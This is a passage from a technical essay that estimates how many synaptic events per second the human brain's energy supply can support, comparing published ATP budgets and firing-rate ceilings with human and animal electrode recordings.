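The 13 percent is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either one changes both the 13 percent and the firing rate it implies severalfold. The estimate for resting potentials is the less reliable of the two, because Lennie assumed that neurons leak less than most experiments have found. If they leak more, maintaining resting potentials uses more energy and leaves less for signals.

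The largest item in the table is also the least understood. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) measured several parts of it. They kept slices of hippocampus from ten-day-old rats alive in a bath, blocked one process at a time with a drug, and used a tiny electrode to measure how much the tissue's oxygen use fell.

Blocking the turnover of actin, a protein that cells continually assemble into filaments and take apart, cut oxygen use by 25 percent. Blocking the turnover of microtubules, the stiffer tubes of the cell's skeleton, cut it by 22 percent. Stopping lipid and protein synthesis together cut it by 18 percent, nearly all because of the lipids, since blocking protein synthesis alone had no detectable effect. The actin result falls between those of an earlier experiment on cultured neurons, which suggested that actin turnover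 accounts for half of all energy use, and an earlier model, which put it at less than 1 percent.

These percentages don't carry over to an adult brain. The slices were almost silent, so upkeep made up a larger share of their energy use, and their young neurons were still building branches. The slices used 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre per minute, against about 1.3 for the awake human brain. If the three processes used the same absolute amount of energy in both, they would take about 23 percent of the human brain's energy, compared with 65 percent of the slices'. The figure could be lower, because actin turnover and the synthesis of lipids and proteins decline as the brain matures.

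The budgets also don't fully account for glia. *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* reports that glial cells consistently account for 20 to 25 percent of oxidative metabolism in imaging studies of living human and rodent cortex. In the human cortex that would be about 1 watt, roughly twice what Lennie assigns to glial resting potentials. The rat budgets include glia only as part of the 4 percent for recycling transmitter.

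Some of the missing energy probably goes to clearing the potassium that neurons release when they fire, and that part belongs in the energy per event. The energy glia use at rest, like the energy that keeps vesicles acidic, instead reduces the share available for events.

### Shares from 13 to 80 percent

Lennie's 13 percent is far below most other estimates. However, according to *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies*, researchers in the first decade of functional brain imaging widely believed that signalling took only a few percent of the brain's energy, partly because active regions seemed to get their extra energy mainly from glycolysis, which yields little ATP.

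Later magnetic resonance studies suggested otherwise. These studies track the turnover of metabolites and transmitters in living tissue, which shows how closely energy use follows signalling. AI Impacts quotes a 2001 review by Laughlin, in which such studies attribute 80 percent of the cortex's energy consumption to signalling and less than 15 percent to resting potentials and leakage from organelles. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* describes a similar result from Hyder and colleagues, who found that non-signalling consumption is about a quarter of signalling consumption in both rats and humans.

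Other summaries give wide ranges. *The restless brain* attributes 60 to 80 percent of the brain's energy use to spikes and the glutamate cycling they cause, but advises caution about the basis for the estimate. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* (Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston, 2013) gives 20 to 60 percent.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as signalling. Howarth and colleagues include resting potentials, since a neuron can't fire without one, and so find that signalling takes 75 percent of the energy in the rat's cortex. Without resting potentials, the share falls to 60 percent, with 16 percent for spikes and 44 percent for synapses. Engl and colleagues also include the pumping that maintains resting potentials when they write that about half of the brain's energy goes directly to information processing. Lennie's figure for pumping is also about half, and almost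 three-quarters of that goes to resting potentials.

Percentages of different totals are also easy to confuse. AI Impacts compares Lennie's result with Attwell and Laughlin's 47 percent, but the 47 percent is the share of signalling energy used by spikes alone, without their synapses. A footnote on the same page gives Lennie's own figure as about 23 percent, which is the share of the pump's energy rather than the cortex's.

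| Estimate | Tissue | What counts as signalling | Share of total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie | Human cortex | Ions moved by spikes and synaptic inputs | 13% |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cortex | Spikes and synapses | 60% |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cortex | Spikes, synapses and resting potentials | 75% |
| Hyder and colleagues | Rat and human brain | Energy use associated with neural and synaptic activity | about 80% |

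Even with the same definition, the rat's 60 percent is more than four times Lennie's share for the human. The two budgets have similar estimates for maintaining resting potentials, about 4.1 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute in the rat's cortex and 4.5 in the human's. But a gram of human cortex uses only about 12 micromoles per minute in total, compared with a measured 33 to 50 in the rat, so maintaining resting potentials takes a much larger fraction of the human supply.

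Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If a human neuron gets about as much energy as a rat's but needs 2.6 times as much to maintain its resting potential, as Lennie calculated, it has less left for signals. The finding is consistent with Lennie's low share for signals but doesn't confirm it, because it covers only the total energy each neuron uses, not how much goes to signals. Larger neurons might also need less energy to maintain than Lennie's scaling implies.

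The rat share also depends on an assumed firing rate. Howarth and colleagues added up the energy needed for four spikes per second. At one spike per second, with the energy for resting potentials and housekeeping unchanged, spikes and synapses would use 27 percent of the total instead of 60. Using the 60 percent to estimate a firing rate would be circular, because dividing the energy for spikes and synapses by the energy of one spike returns the assumed four spikes per second. Lennie's subtraction avoids this problem because it doesn't need a firing rate.

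The magnetic resonance results are harder to reconcile with Lennie's estimate, since they include humans and don't depend on summing the energy of assumed spikes. They also conflict with the ouabain experiments. More than 90 percent of the energy Lennie assigns to a spike goes to the sodium-potassium pump. If spikes and synapses took 80 percent of all the ATP, the pump would use over 70 percent for them alone, but stopping it with ouabain saves only about half.

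Experiments with ouabain may underestimate how much energy the pump uses. In the slices that Engl and colleagues studied, ouabain halved oxygen consumption only when the bath contained no calcium. With calcium present, the drop was not statistically significant. They suggest that stopping the pump lets calcium build up inside the cells, which then use energy to remove it, offsetting part of the drop in oxygen consumption. Magnetic resonance may instead overestimate the energy used for signalling, by including upkeep that rises and falls with it.

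Neither method establishes how much of the brain's power the events can use. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* (January 2026) still attributes most of the cortex's energy demand to spikes and synaptic transmission. According to News.at's *80-Mio-Dollar-Projekt* (2026), an article about a new international research initiative, researchers still do not understand how the brain takes up, distributes and uses its energy.

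### Levy and Calvert's audit of computation

Levy and Calvert divided the energy differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021). To find how many synapses a neuron should have if evolution favours the most information per joule, they had to separate the energy a neuron uses to compute from the energy it uses to send the result.

In their definition, a neuron computes by combining its synaptic inputs until it reaches the threshold for a spike. Computation therefore uses energy mostly to reverse the ion flows those inputs cause. Sending the spike down the axon and releasing transmitter at the far end count as communication.

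One estimate starts with the brain's glucose supply, subtracts the energy lost as heat, and separates the cortex from other regions. It then uses the physics of membranes and synapses to divide the remaining energy, which is carried by ATP, among its uses. In the cortex, computation uses 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

The 2020 preprint estimated 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for communication. Both versions support the main conclusion that communication uses far more energy than computation, but the later version halved the estimate for computation. Anyone who uses that estimate should say which version it comes from.

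The 35-fold ratio looks very different from Lennie's breakdown of a spike, in which the receiving neurons use slightly more energy than everything else combined. Part of the reason is that long-distance communication includes the insulated axons that leave the cortex and run through the white matter beneath it, whereas Lennie counted only axons within the cortex. The 3.5 watts is therefore not a share of Lennie's 4.7 watts.

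Dividing the 0.1 watts by the energy of a synaptic arrival would be a mistake, because the 0.1 watts excludes communication and an arrival's energy includes it. Levy and Calvert count both carrying the spike along the axon and releasing transmitter as communication. The result would be 36 times lower than with their full 3.6 watts, and this mismatch would make the limit on the brain look stricter than it is.

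### Which figure to divide

A safe ceiling has to assume that the events can use all of the power from ATP, which is about 10.7 watts for the whole brain or 4.7 watts for the cortex alone. Resting potentials and housekeeping certainly use some of it, but nobody knows exactly how much, so subtracting their share could make the ceiling too low. The cortical ceiling would be almost eight times the best estimate if the events used Lennie's share of the power, but only 1.25 times if they used 80 percent.

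A best estimate needs the signalling share, even though it is uncertain. In the cortex, 13 percent of the ATP is 0.6 watts and 80 percent is 3.8 watts, so the choice of share changes the estimate about sixfold. Lennie's share fits best with Lennie's energy per spike, because both use the same definition of signalling and the same scaling from rat to human. The magnetic resonance share gives a sensible upper end for the range. Dividing the full ATP supply by an energy per event measured in ATP gives a ceiling, and dividing the signalling share of that supply by the same kind of energy gives a best estimate.

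## Dividing power by cost: the ceilings and how firm they are

Lennie did this division for the human cortex, measuring energy in ATP molecules, and got an average firing rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of synapses gives the number of spikes arriving at synapses per second. Repeating these steps with higher estimates of the available energy gives the ceilings.

### From ATP to a firing rate

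The sodium-potassium pump in the cortex uses 1.7 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute, including 1.3 × 10^21 to maintain resting potentials. The unrounded figures leave 3.9 × 10^20 per minute, or 6.5 × 10^18 per second, for pumping ions back after spikes and synaptic inputs.

Pumping back the ions that one spike moves, including those at its synapses, takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP. The rest is division:

6.5 × 10^18 / (2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^9 spikes per second in the cortex

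3 × 10^9 / (1.9 × 10^10 neurons) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

On this estimate, an average cortical neuron fires about once every six seconds.

The divisor should be 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike rather than the full 2.4 × 10^9, because only the pump's ATP is being divided. The other 2 × 10^8 ATP goes to releasing and recycling transmitter, which Lennie lists separately from the pump's half of the budget. AI Impacts calls the switch to 2.2 × 10^9 a small error and divides by 2.4 × 10^9 instead, which gives 2.7 × 10^9 spikes per second. Across 19 billion neurons, that is 0.14 spikes per second per neuron, but AI Impacts still reports 0.16.

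The two kinds of work overlap a little. In the rat budget, cells let sodium in to expel the calcium that triggers a release and to take up used glutamate, and the pump then has to remove that sodium. Counting this removal as pump work would put the rate at about 0.15, so the choice makes little difference.

### The ceilings in arrivals per second

By the same anatomical figures, the cortex has about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. At a firing rate of 0.16 Hz, they receive 5 × 10^13 spikes per second, and half of those spikes cause a release of neurotransmitter.

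This is an estimate of the cortex's actual activity. To calculate a ceiling, we assume that spikes use all of the cortex's ATP, 5.7 × 10^19 molecules per second. We then divide by the full 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike, because the supply now includes the ATP for transmitter. The resulting average rate is about 1.25 Hz, or 4 × 10^14 arrivals per second. For the whole brain, dividing 1.3 × 10^20 ATP per second by 1.4 × 10^5 ATP per arrival gives about 9 × 10^14 arrivals per second.

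| Calculation | Kind of figure | Average rate in the cortex | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie's best estimate | Estimate, cortex | 0.16 Hz | 5 × 10^13 |
| The same, with the lower sodium–potassium overlap | Estimate, cortex | 0.22 Hz | 7 × 10^13 |
| Lennie's generous case | Optimistic estimate, cortex | 0.94 Hz | 3 × 10^14 |
| All cortical ATP on spikes | Ceiling, cortex | 1.25 Hz | 4 × 10^14 |
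| All brain ATP, at the cortical cost per arrival | Ceiling, whole brain | – | 9 × 10^14 |
| All brain ATP, at a low cost per arrival (4.8 × 10^-15 joules) | Cautious ceiling, whole brain | – | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle: 10 watts at 5 × 10^-15 joules | Ceiling, whole brain | – | 2 × 10^15 |

The values from 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second are therefore ceilings, and the best estimate for the cortex lies below the whole range. The middle of the range, about 3 × 10^14, is about six times the best estimate of the actual number of arrivals.

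The cautious ceiling, which assumes low-energy spikes and a low chance of transmitter release, is a little above 10^15 synaptic operations per second. It would rise to 2.8 × 10^15 with the older textbook yield of 38 ATP per glucose molecule. Merkle's bound is in the same range.

The whole-brain figures use the cortical energy per arrival, which may be too high for the cerebellum. By Herculano-Houzel's averages, a cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as a cerebellar one, so the cerebellum takes only about an eighth of the brain's supply, even though it holds about 80 percent of the neurons. If arrivals there used half as much energy as in the cortex, the whole-brain ceiling would rise by about 13 percent. To double the ceiling, they would have to use about a tenth as much.

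The best estimate is also open to dispute. If 80 percent of the cortex's ATP went to spikes and the synapses they activate, as the magnetic resonance studies suggest, neurons would average 1 Hz and cortical synapses would receive 3.3 × 10^14 spikes per second, only a fifth below the cortex's ceiling.

Dividing the 3.6 watts in Levy and Calvert's audit by 1.1 × 10^-14 joules per arrival gives a similar upper value, about 3 × 10^14 arrivals per second. This is probably too high as an estimate, because some of the power goes to axons in the white matter, which the energy per arrival doesn't include.

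### How far the best estimate could move

The 0.16 Hz estimate is much less certain than the ceilings because it depends on the small difference between the pump's share of the cortex's ATP, 50 percent, and the 38 percent used for resting potentials. Published values for the pump's share range from 40 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, spikes use less than 2 percent of the ATP and the rate drops to 0.02 Hz, or one spike every 50 seconds. At 60 percent, the rate nearly doubles to 0.30 Hz.

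A pump share of 38 percent would leave no energy for spikes. This suggests that the pump share and Lennie's figure for resting potentials can't be wrong independently. If the pump used so little, resting potentials would have to use less than Lennie assumed.

The same problem arises if the pump's share is right but the figure for resting potentials is wrong. If resting potentials used 30 percent more ATP, none would remain for spikes, and if they used 30 percent less, the rate would double to about 0.32 Hz. Most experiments have found leakier neurons, which suggests the lower rates.

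Glucose consumption matters almost as much. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute, the highest value Lennie found, increases the cortex's ATP supply by half but more than triples the firing rate, to 0.51 Hz. Maintaining resting potentials takes the same amount of ATP, so a large part of the increase goes to spikes.

For the same reason, a small rise in energy use could support much more activity. By Lennie's energy breakdown, 5 percent more ATP in the cortex, a generous estimate of what mental effort adds, would support about 40 percent more spikes if all of it went to them. The average firing rate would still be only about 0.22 Hz.

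Changes to the energy of a spike have smaller effects. The calculation's supplement works through them one at a time:

| Change to one input | Resulting average rate |
|---|---|
| 20 percent of arrivals fail to cause a release, instead of 50 | 0.12 Hz |
| 80 percent fail | 0.24 Hz |
| Axons and dendrites are 25 percent thicker | 0.26 Hz |
| The cortex has half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 Hz |
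| Every axon within the cortex has myelin | 0.18 Hz |
| Spikes in stellate cells, a minority type, use half as much energy | 0.17 Hz |

Thicker fibres raise the rate because Lennie holds the total volume of the fibres constant. A thicker axon has more membrane per millimetre, but the fibres have to be shorter, so their total membrane area falls by a fifth. Both spikes and resting potentials then use less ATP.

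If 80 percent of arrivals fail to trigger a release, the cortex has energy for about 8 × 10^13 arrivals and 1.6 × 10^13 releases per second. If 20 percent fail, it has energy for half as many arrivals, 4 × 10^13, but twice as many releases, 3.2 × 10^13.

It is unclear which failure rate is closer to the truth. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that the early budgets assumed too low a chance of release and therefore made spikes appear to use more energy than synapses. That criticism fits the rat budget, which used a 25 percent chance, better than it fits Lennie's, which used 50 percent and already assigned the largest share of a spike's energy to the receiving neurons.

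Levy and Calvert's work suggests a lower release count. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their 2021 paper, predicts that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire. Averaged over the cortex, the number of transmissions a neuron receives for each spike should roughly equal the number of releases each spike causes. The human budget uses 8,750 releases per spike. With 2,500, each spike would use less energy in the receiving neurons, so the same budget would allow a higher average firing rate, about 0.27 Hz. Total releases would still fall by half, to 1.3 × 10^13 per second.

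No single change in the supplement raises the rate above 0.51 Hz. Lennie had to combine five changes to reach 0.94 Hz: only a quarter of arrivals trigger release, a quarter of the axons have myelin, fibres are 25 percent thicker, glucose consumption is 0.50 micromoles per gram per minute, and the pump uses 60 percent of the ATP. This generous case gives 3 × 10^14 arrivals per second but only about 8 × 10^13 releases. The strict ceiling is higher, because this case still sets ATP aside for resting potentials and upkeep.

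Using more recent cell counts, Herculano-Houzel gives the human cortex 16 billion neurons and predicts that they use 240 micromoles of glucose per minute. The calculation above used 19 billion neurons and 190 micromoles, so each neuron now has more energy. With the other inputs unchanged, including the energy per cell and per spike, the firing rate triples to about 0.48 Hz and the cortex has 1.3 × 10^14 arrivals per second. Herculano-Houzel multiplied the average glucose use per neuron across six species by the human neuron count to get the 240 micromoles, so it's less direct than a measurement of human cortex.

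### A different model of the same budget

*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* estimates firing rates without using a fixed energy per spike taken from the rat. It uses the severalfold changes in the brain's glucose use and synapse density between birth and adulthood. It models glucose use as the sum of three sodium flows that the pump has to reverse: a leak at rest, an inflow with each spike, and an inflow through synapses. Fitting this sum to measurements at different ages gives a firing rate for each region.

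Across rats, cats, monkeys and humans, the rates average about 1 Hz. For adult humans, the fitted formula gives about 0.6 Hz in the frontal cortex and 1.3 Hz in the visual and temporal cortices. Only the frontal fit is good, with a correlation of 0.93 between model and data. The correlation is 0.35 for the temporal cortex and 0.11 for the visual cortex, so those two rates are much less reliable.

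Most of the gap between 0.16 Hz and these values comes from one assumption. In the model, essentially all glucose use goes to the pump, which leaves out the housekeeping that takes nearly half of the ATP in Lennie's budget. If the pump took all of the ATP in Lennie's budget too, with resting potentials unchanged, the rate would be 0.84 Hz. The two calculations therefore differ mainly in how they treat housekeeping, and the 1 Hz figure is better read as a high estimate than as independent evidence against 0.16 Hz.

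The arrivals also stay within the ceilings. The model's human synapse densities are about half of Lennie's, and at the model's rates a cortex of the same volume would have 1 to 2 × 10^14 arrivals per second.

AI Impacts notes that this dispute could change the result only by a factor of eight, even if essentially all of the brain's energy went to signalling. That factor is correct for the cortex's own energy, but it would be about 18 if the cortex could use the ATP of the entire brain.

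Most of this uncertainty doesn't affect the ceilings. They don't depend on the pump's share or the figure for resting potentials, and an error in the glucose figure changes them only in proportion. If glucose use is 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute, the cortical ceiling rises from 4 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^14. The remaining uncertainty is mostly in the energy per arrival, where the lowest reasonable value is a little under half of Lennie's.

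### More synapses mean fewer spikes

The ceiling limits the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. The two also affect each other, because a spike uses more energy when it reaches more synapses.

Suppose that each neuron makes S synapses, and that the cortex has P molecules of ATP per second for spikes. One spike uses a + bS, where a is the ATP that carries it through the neuron and b is the ATP used at each synapse it reaches. With half of arrivals causing a release, the human budget gives a ≈ 9.4 × 10^8 and b ≈ 82,000. Then:

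spikes per second = P / (a + bS)

arrivals per second = S × P / (a + bS) = P / (a/S + b)

Adding synapses increases the energy each spike uses, so the number of spikes falls. The number of arrivals still rises, because the energy for carrying a spike through the neuron is spread over more synapses. As S grows, a/S shrinks towards zero and the number of arrivals approaches its upper limit, P/b.

If all of the cortex's ATP went to spikes, the limit P/b would be 6.9 × 10^14 arrivals per second. The cortex would reach half of this limit with 11,500 synapses per neuron, and 60 percent with 17,500.

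| Synapses in the cortex | Synapses per neuron | ATP per spike | Highest average rate | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5,300 | 1.4 × 10^9 | 2.2 Hz | 2.2 × 10^14 |
| 3.3 × 10^14 | 17,500 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 1.3 Hz | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 53,000 | 5.3 × 10^9 | 0.57 Hz | 5.7 × 10^14 |
| Without limit | Without limit | Without limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 6.9 × 10^14 |

Increasing the number of synapses from 10^14 to 10^15 raises the maximum number of arrivals per second only 2.6-fold, because the highest possible firing rate falls almost fourfold. Combining 10^15 synapses with 2.2 Hz, the highest rate possible with 10^14, would give 2.2 × 10^15 arrivals per second, but the cortex would need nearly four times its ATP supply.

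The lower overlap between sodium and potassium currents reduces a to about 2.9 × 10^8 and leaves b unchanged. At 17,500 synapses per neuron, this raises the ceiling to 5.8 × 10^14, or 83 percent of the limit, which does not change. If spikes turn out to use even less energy, the cortical ceiling could therefore rise by only another fifth.

Each release uses about 164,000 ATP at the synapse, regardless of the number of synapses or the probability of release. The cortex's whole energy supply could therefore support at most 3.5 × 10^14 releases per second, even if carrying spikes to the synapses took no energy. The limit on spike arrivals is less firm, because b falls as more arrivals fail to trigger a release.

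The formula also holds axon length constant, so extra synapses have to fit more closely together. Real neurons with more synapses tend to have longer axons. If the spacing stays the same, a grows in proportion to S and the energy per arrival doesn't change. The ceiling on arrivals then stays at about 4 × 10^14 for any number of synapses, and the highest firing rate is inversely proportional to that number.

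*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* makes this argument across species. Synapse spacing varies little between mammals, but neurons in larger brains have longer fibres and therefore more synapses. Estimates from glucose use suggest that the average firing rate scales as cortical volume to the power −0.15, so neurons in a cortex a thousand times larger would fire at about a third of the rate. Because these rates are derived from energy use, they don't test the energy budget.

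Karbowski's equation for glucose use has the same structure, with one term for resting neurons, one that grows with the firing rate, and one that grows with synapse density multiplied by the rate of incoming spikes. If the incoming spikes arrive at the average firing rate, the last two terms add up to the firing rate times an expression of the form a + bS.

### How many neurons can be active at once

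If the rest are silent, 1 neuron in 312 can fire at 50 Hz, or about 60 million of the cortex's 19 billion. At 100 Hz, the energy supports half as many. The generous case would allow 1 in 53 at 50 Hz, and even a cortex that spent all of its ATP on spikes could keep only about 1 in 40 firing at that rate.

Lennie also calculated what higher averages would require if resting potentials and upkeep continued as normal:

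| Average rate across the cortex | Energy the cortex would need |
|---|---|
| 0.16 Hz | 44 percent of the brain's normal supply |
| 1.6 Hz | More than twice its own normal use |
| 1.8 Hz | As much as the whole brain normally uses |
| 13 Hz | As much as the whole body normally uses |
| 100 Hz | 79 times its own normal use |

The energy for upkeep doesn't grow with firing, so a tenfold increase from 0.16 to 1.6 Hz only slightly more than doubles the total. At higher rates, spikes use most of the energy and the total rises almost in proportion to the rate. With the inputs of the generous case, the cortex would need the whole brain's supply at 3.1 Hz instead of 1.8 Hz. At 100 Hz it would use about seven times as much energy as the rest of the body and the brain together.

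Single regions can sustain more activity than the average suggests, because blood flow and glucose use can rise locally. In the visual cortex, glucose use increases by about half when a person goes from darkness or closed eyes to watching a rich, flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that if the neurons had been silent in the dark, the extra energy would support an average of 0.80 Hz, or 1 neuron in 63 firing at 50 Hz. If they had already been firing at 3 Hz, each spike would have to use less energy than the budget assumes, and the same increase would support another 2 Hz, or 1 neuron in 25. He considers 1 in 63 more likely. Because the visual cortex is among the most active parts of the cortex, he doubts that a larger fraction of neurons is ever active at once elsewhere.

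Keeping only a small fraction of neurons active can be the most energy-efficient way to represent information, so it needn't be a handicap. Suppose that keeping a neuron at rest takes one unit of energy and firing at 50 Hz takes another 100, which is close to the human figures. To represent 1,000 different things with a separate neuron for each, a brain needs 1,000 neurons with one active at a time, which takes 1,100 units. If it uses a pair of active neurons for each thing instead, 46 neurons are enough, because they form 1,035 different pairs. This takes 246 units, 46 for rest and 200 for firing. Groups of three need only 20 neurons but take 320 units, because the third active neuron adds 100 units while having fewer neurons saves only 26.

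The code that represents 1,000 things with the least energy therefore has about 4 percent of its neurons active. For 100 things, a code with one active neuron out of 100 uses slightly less energy than a code with two active out of 15, so the best fraction is 1 percent. Lennie reports the same range, 1 to 4 percent, from a model of this kind, and cites a figure of about 3 percent from an earlier analysis by Levy and Baxter.

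The whole cortex could not sustain even these fractions. If 3 percent of a region's neurons fire at 50 Hz, the region averages 1.5 Hz, almost ten times the average rate that the energy supply can support across the cortex. At most about a tenth of the cortex could work this way at one time, and less if neurons elsewhere fired at all. Lennie takes this as a physical reason for attention, because the brain has to direct energy to the regions that a task needs, and the total supply limits how many demanding tasks it can do at once.

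## Checking the ceiling against recorded firing rates

Electrodes can record spikes directly, so they can be used to check rates calculated from energy alone. Lennie's figures imply that neurons in the human cortex average about 0.16 Hz, and that they could not average more than about 1.25 Hz even if all of the cortex's ATP went to spikes and the transmitter they release. Recordings from the human cortex mostly give averages between 0.1 and 1.4 Hz. These rates fit the ceiling fairly well, but many are several times higher than the best estimate of 0.16 Hz.

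### Rates in other mammals

Carlsmith concludes from recordings in living brains that neurons usually fire at 0.01 to 10 Hz. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, a 2012 survey by Barth and Poulet that he cites, lists rates for rat neurons that are almost all below 10 Hz. The neuroscientists he consulted tended to assume rates of 1 to 10 Hz.

Average firing rates differ widely between experiments. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) quotes a study of rat cortex by Kerr and colleagues that found rates below 0.1 Hz with both electrical and optical methods. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives means of 1.5 to 4 Hz for rodents. A study of visual areas, also quoted by AI Impacts, found about 4 Hz in anaesthetised cats watching video. In awake macaques it found 18 Hz during video and 14 Hz in front of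 a blank screen, but it included only cells that responded to visual stimuli.

The energy calculation limits the mean firing rate, which can also be far above the median neuron's rate. *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) described firing rates as roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most neurons in such a population fire slowly, and a few fast ones produce much of the activity.

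Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, found that another skewed curve, the gamma distribution, fits better because it allows for more slow neurons. They fitted it to recordings from the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that about 15 percent of the neurons there fire less than once in 100 seconds, another 25 percent less than once a second, and 25 percent more than ten times a second. The fitted curve has a mean of 8.5 Hz when silent neurons are excluded and about 7.4 Hz when they are included.

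A firing rate of 7.4 Hz is 46 times Lennie's human figure, but a rodent's energy supply could probably support it. Raising the rate in Howarth and colleagues' rat budget from 4 to 7.4 Hz increases the cortex's total energy use from about 27 to 41 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, which is within the measured range of 33 to 50. Mouse brains also use about 30 percent more glucose per gram than rat brains.

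### Cells that electrodes miss

For decades, researchers recorded spikes by pushing a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up a neuron firing vigorously, which favoured neurons with high firing rates. Experimenters had to search for active neurons even though hundreds of neurons lie within about 50 micrometres of the tip, close enough to detect.

Shoham and colleagues (2005), in *How silent is the brain*, argued from this kind of mismatch that recordings miss most neurons. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may be silent. If the detected tenth produced all the spikes, the average rate across all neurons would be a tenth of the recorded rate. AI Impacts therefore divides the cat and macaque rates by ten, which gives roughly 0.3 to 1.8 Hz.

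The best evidence against such a large silent majority comes from juxtacellular recording, in which a glass pipette touches one cell at a time. This lets the experimenter find a cell without waiting for it to fire. In the mouse barrel cortex, only 14 of 106 neurons (13 percent) fired less than once in 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun conclude that the missing neurons mostly fire slowly and that there is no separate silent population.

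Part of the disagreement is over what "silent" means. Shoham and colleagues meant cells that fire too rarely for an electrode to detect easily, and some of those would meet the threshold of one spike in 100 seconds. They also expected the proportion of silent cells to vary between regions, and named inhibitory interneurons and cerebellar Purkinje cells as active types. A sample of 106 cells from one touch area in mice can't establish the proportion for the cat's visual cortex, let alone the human brain.

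Modern silicon probes reduce the bias because researchers insert them without searching for active cells. They still miss silent neurons, and sorting software has trouble isolating a neuron that fires only a few times. According to Levenstein and Okun, anatomy suggests that one set of mouse recordings should have contained about twice as many neurons as it did. The probes also pick up spikes that the software can't assign to any one cell, typically 20 to 50 for every 100 it can assign. If the missing neurons produced those spikes, the true average firing rate would be 60 to 75 percent of the recorded one.

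The barrel cortex recordings also suggest a correction of this size. The slower half of the neurons produced only 4.1 percent of the spikes, so a probe that missed all of them would give an average firing rate 1.9 times the true one. Dividing by ten may be reasonable for the old hand-guided electrodes, but it is too much for silicon probes.

A small sample can also underestimate the average firing rate if a few very fast neurons produce a large share of the spikes and the recording happens to miss them.

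### Recordings from people

Researchers can record from single human neurons when surgeons open the skull to treat epilepsy, tumours or movement disorders. Since 2021, several groups have used Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles that record from 384 points at once. The points are 20 micrometres apart, compared with at least 150 in the devices commonly used in people before.

Paulk, Kfir and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings with single-cell resolution in human cortex*, recorded from three patients, one of them awake, and sorted the neurons by spike shape. Neurons with broad negative spikes, which are usually excitatory, averaged 0.3 Hz, and those with narrow negative spikes, which are usually inhibitory, averaged 0.4 Hz. The largest group had positive spikes, which may come from axons, and averaged 1.1 Hz. The average weighted by group size is about 0.8 Hz.

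Correcting for missed neurons as in the mouse would lower this to between 0.5 and 0.6 Hz. Correcting for anaesthesia would raise it. Paulk and colleagues found higher rates in the awake patient, and the review *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* cites a study in which the anaesthetic propofol cut cortical firing by more than 80 percent. If the two anaesthetised patients' neurons fired at a fifth of the normal rate, the average in the awake patient would be around 1.5 Hz before correcting for missed neurons.

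The same review says average firing rates in the human cortex typically range from 0.1 to 1.4 Hz, though some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. It attributes the differences mainly to how researchers detect spikes and assign them to cells. In one study of sleeping patients, pyramidal cells averaged about 0.3 Hz and interneurons about 2 Hz. If interneurons make up a fifth of cortical neurons, the overall average is about 0.64 Hz. Sleep may not have lowered this average much, since a 2016 study found no significant difference in cortical firing between sleep and waking.

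Newer studies have recorded from many more neurons in awake people. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) recorded 685 neurons in eight people listening to sentences. Only 61 percent responded to speech, so the probes picked up more than the cells most involved in the task. But the recordings typically lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, long enough for a neuron firing at 0.16 Hz to produce about 100 to 140 spikes. A neuron firing at 0.01 Hz would produce six to nine, probably too few to identify it.

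Researchers usually record from tissue that surgeons are about to remove, so it is rarely healthy. In *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges*, Silva, Marathe and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,152 neurons in awake patients, all from tissue that doctors had identified as a source of seizures. They studied the abnormal bursts that occur between seizures and chose sites where these were common. Depending on the site, 23 to 85 percent of the neurons changed their firing around a burst. The average firing rate in such tissue could be higher or lower than normal.

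Researchers also tend to leave out quiet recordings. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode*, a 2026 study that reused the data from Paulk and colleagues, excluded the third patient because that recording had so few spikes. Excluding the patient was sensible for a study of how many neurons a probe can separate, but would bias an average firing rate upwards.

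The human recordings therefore suggest an average of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, with a lot of uncertainty. An average of 0.16 Hz remains possible if the probes miss many more neurons in people than in mice.

### What an average of 1 Hz would require

At a firing rate of 1 Hz, the cortex would need 2.5 × 10^21 ATP per minute to pump back the ions that spikes and synaptic inputs move, plus about 2 × 10^20 to release and recycle transmitter. Lennie's budget leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for the pumping, about a sixth of the amount needed. The table shows how much each value in the calculation would have to change to close the gap by itself.

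| Input | Lennie's value | Value needed for 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|
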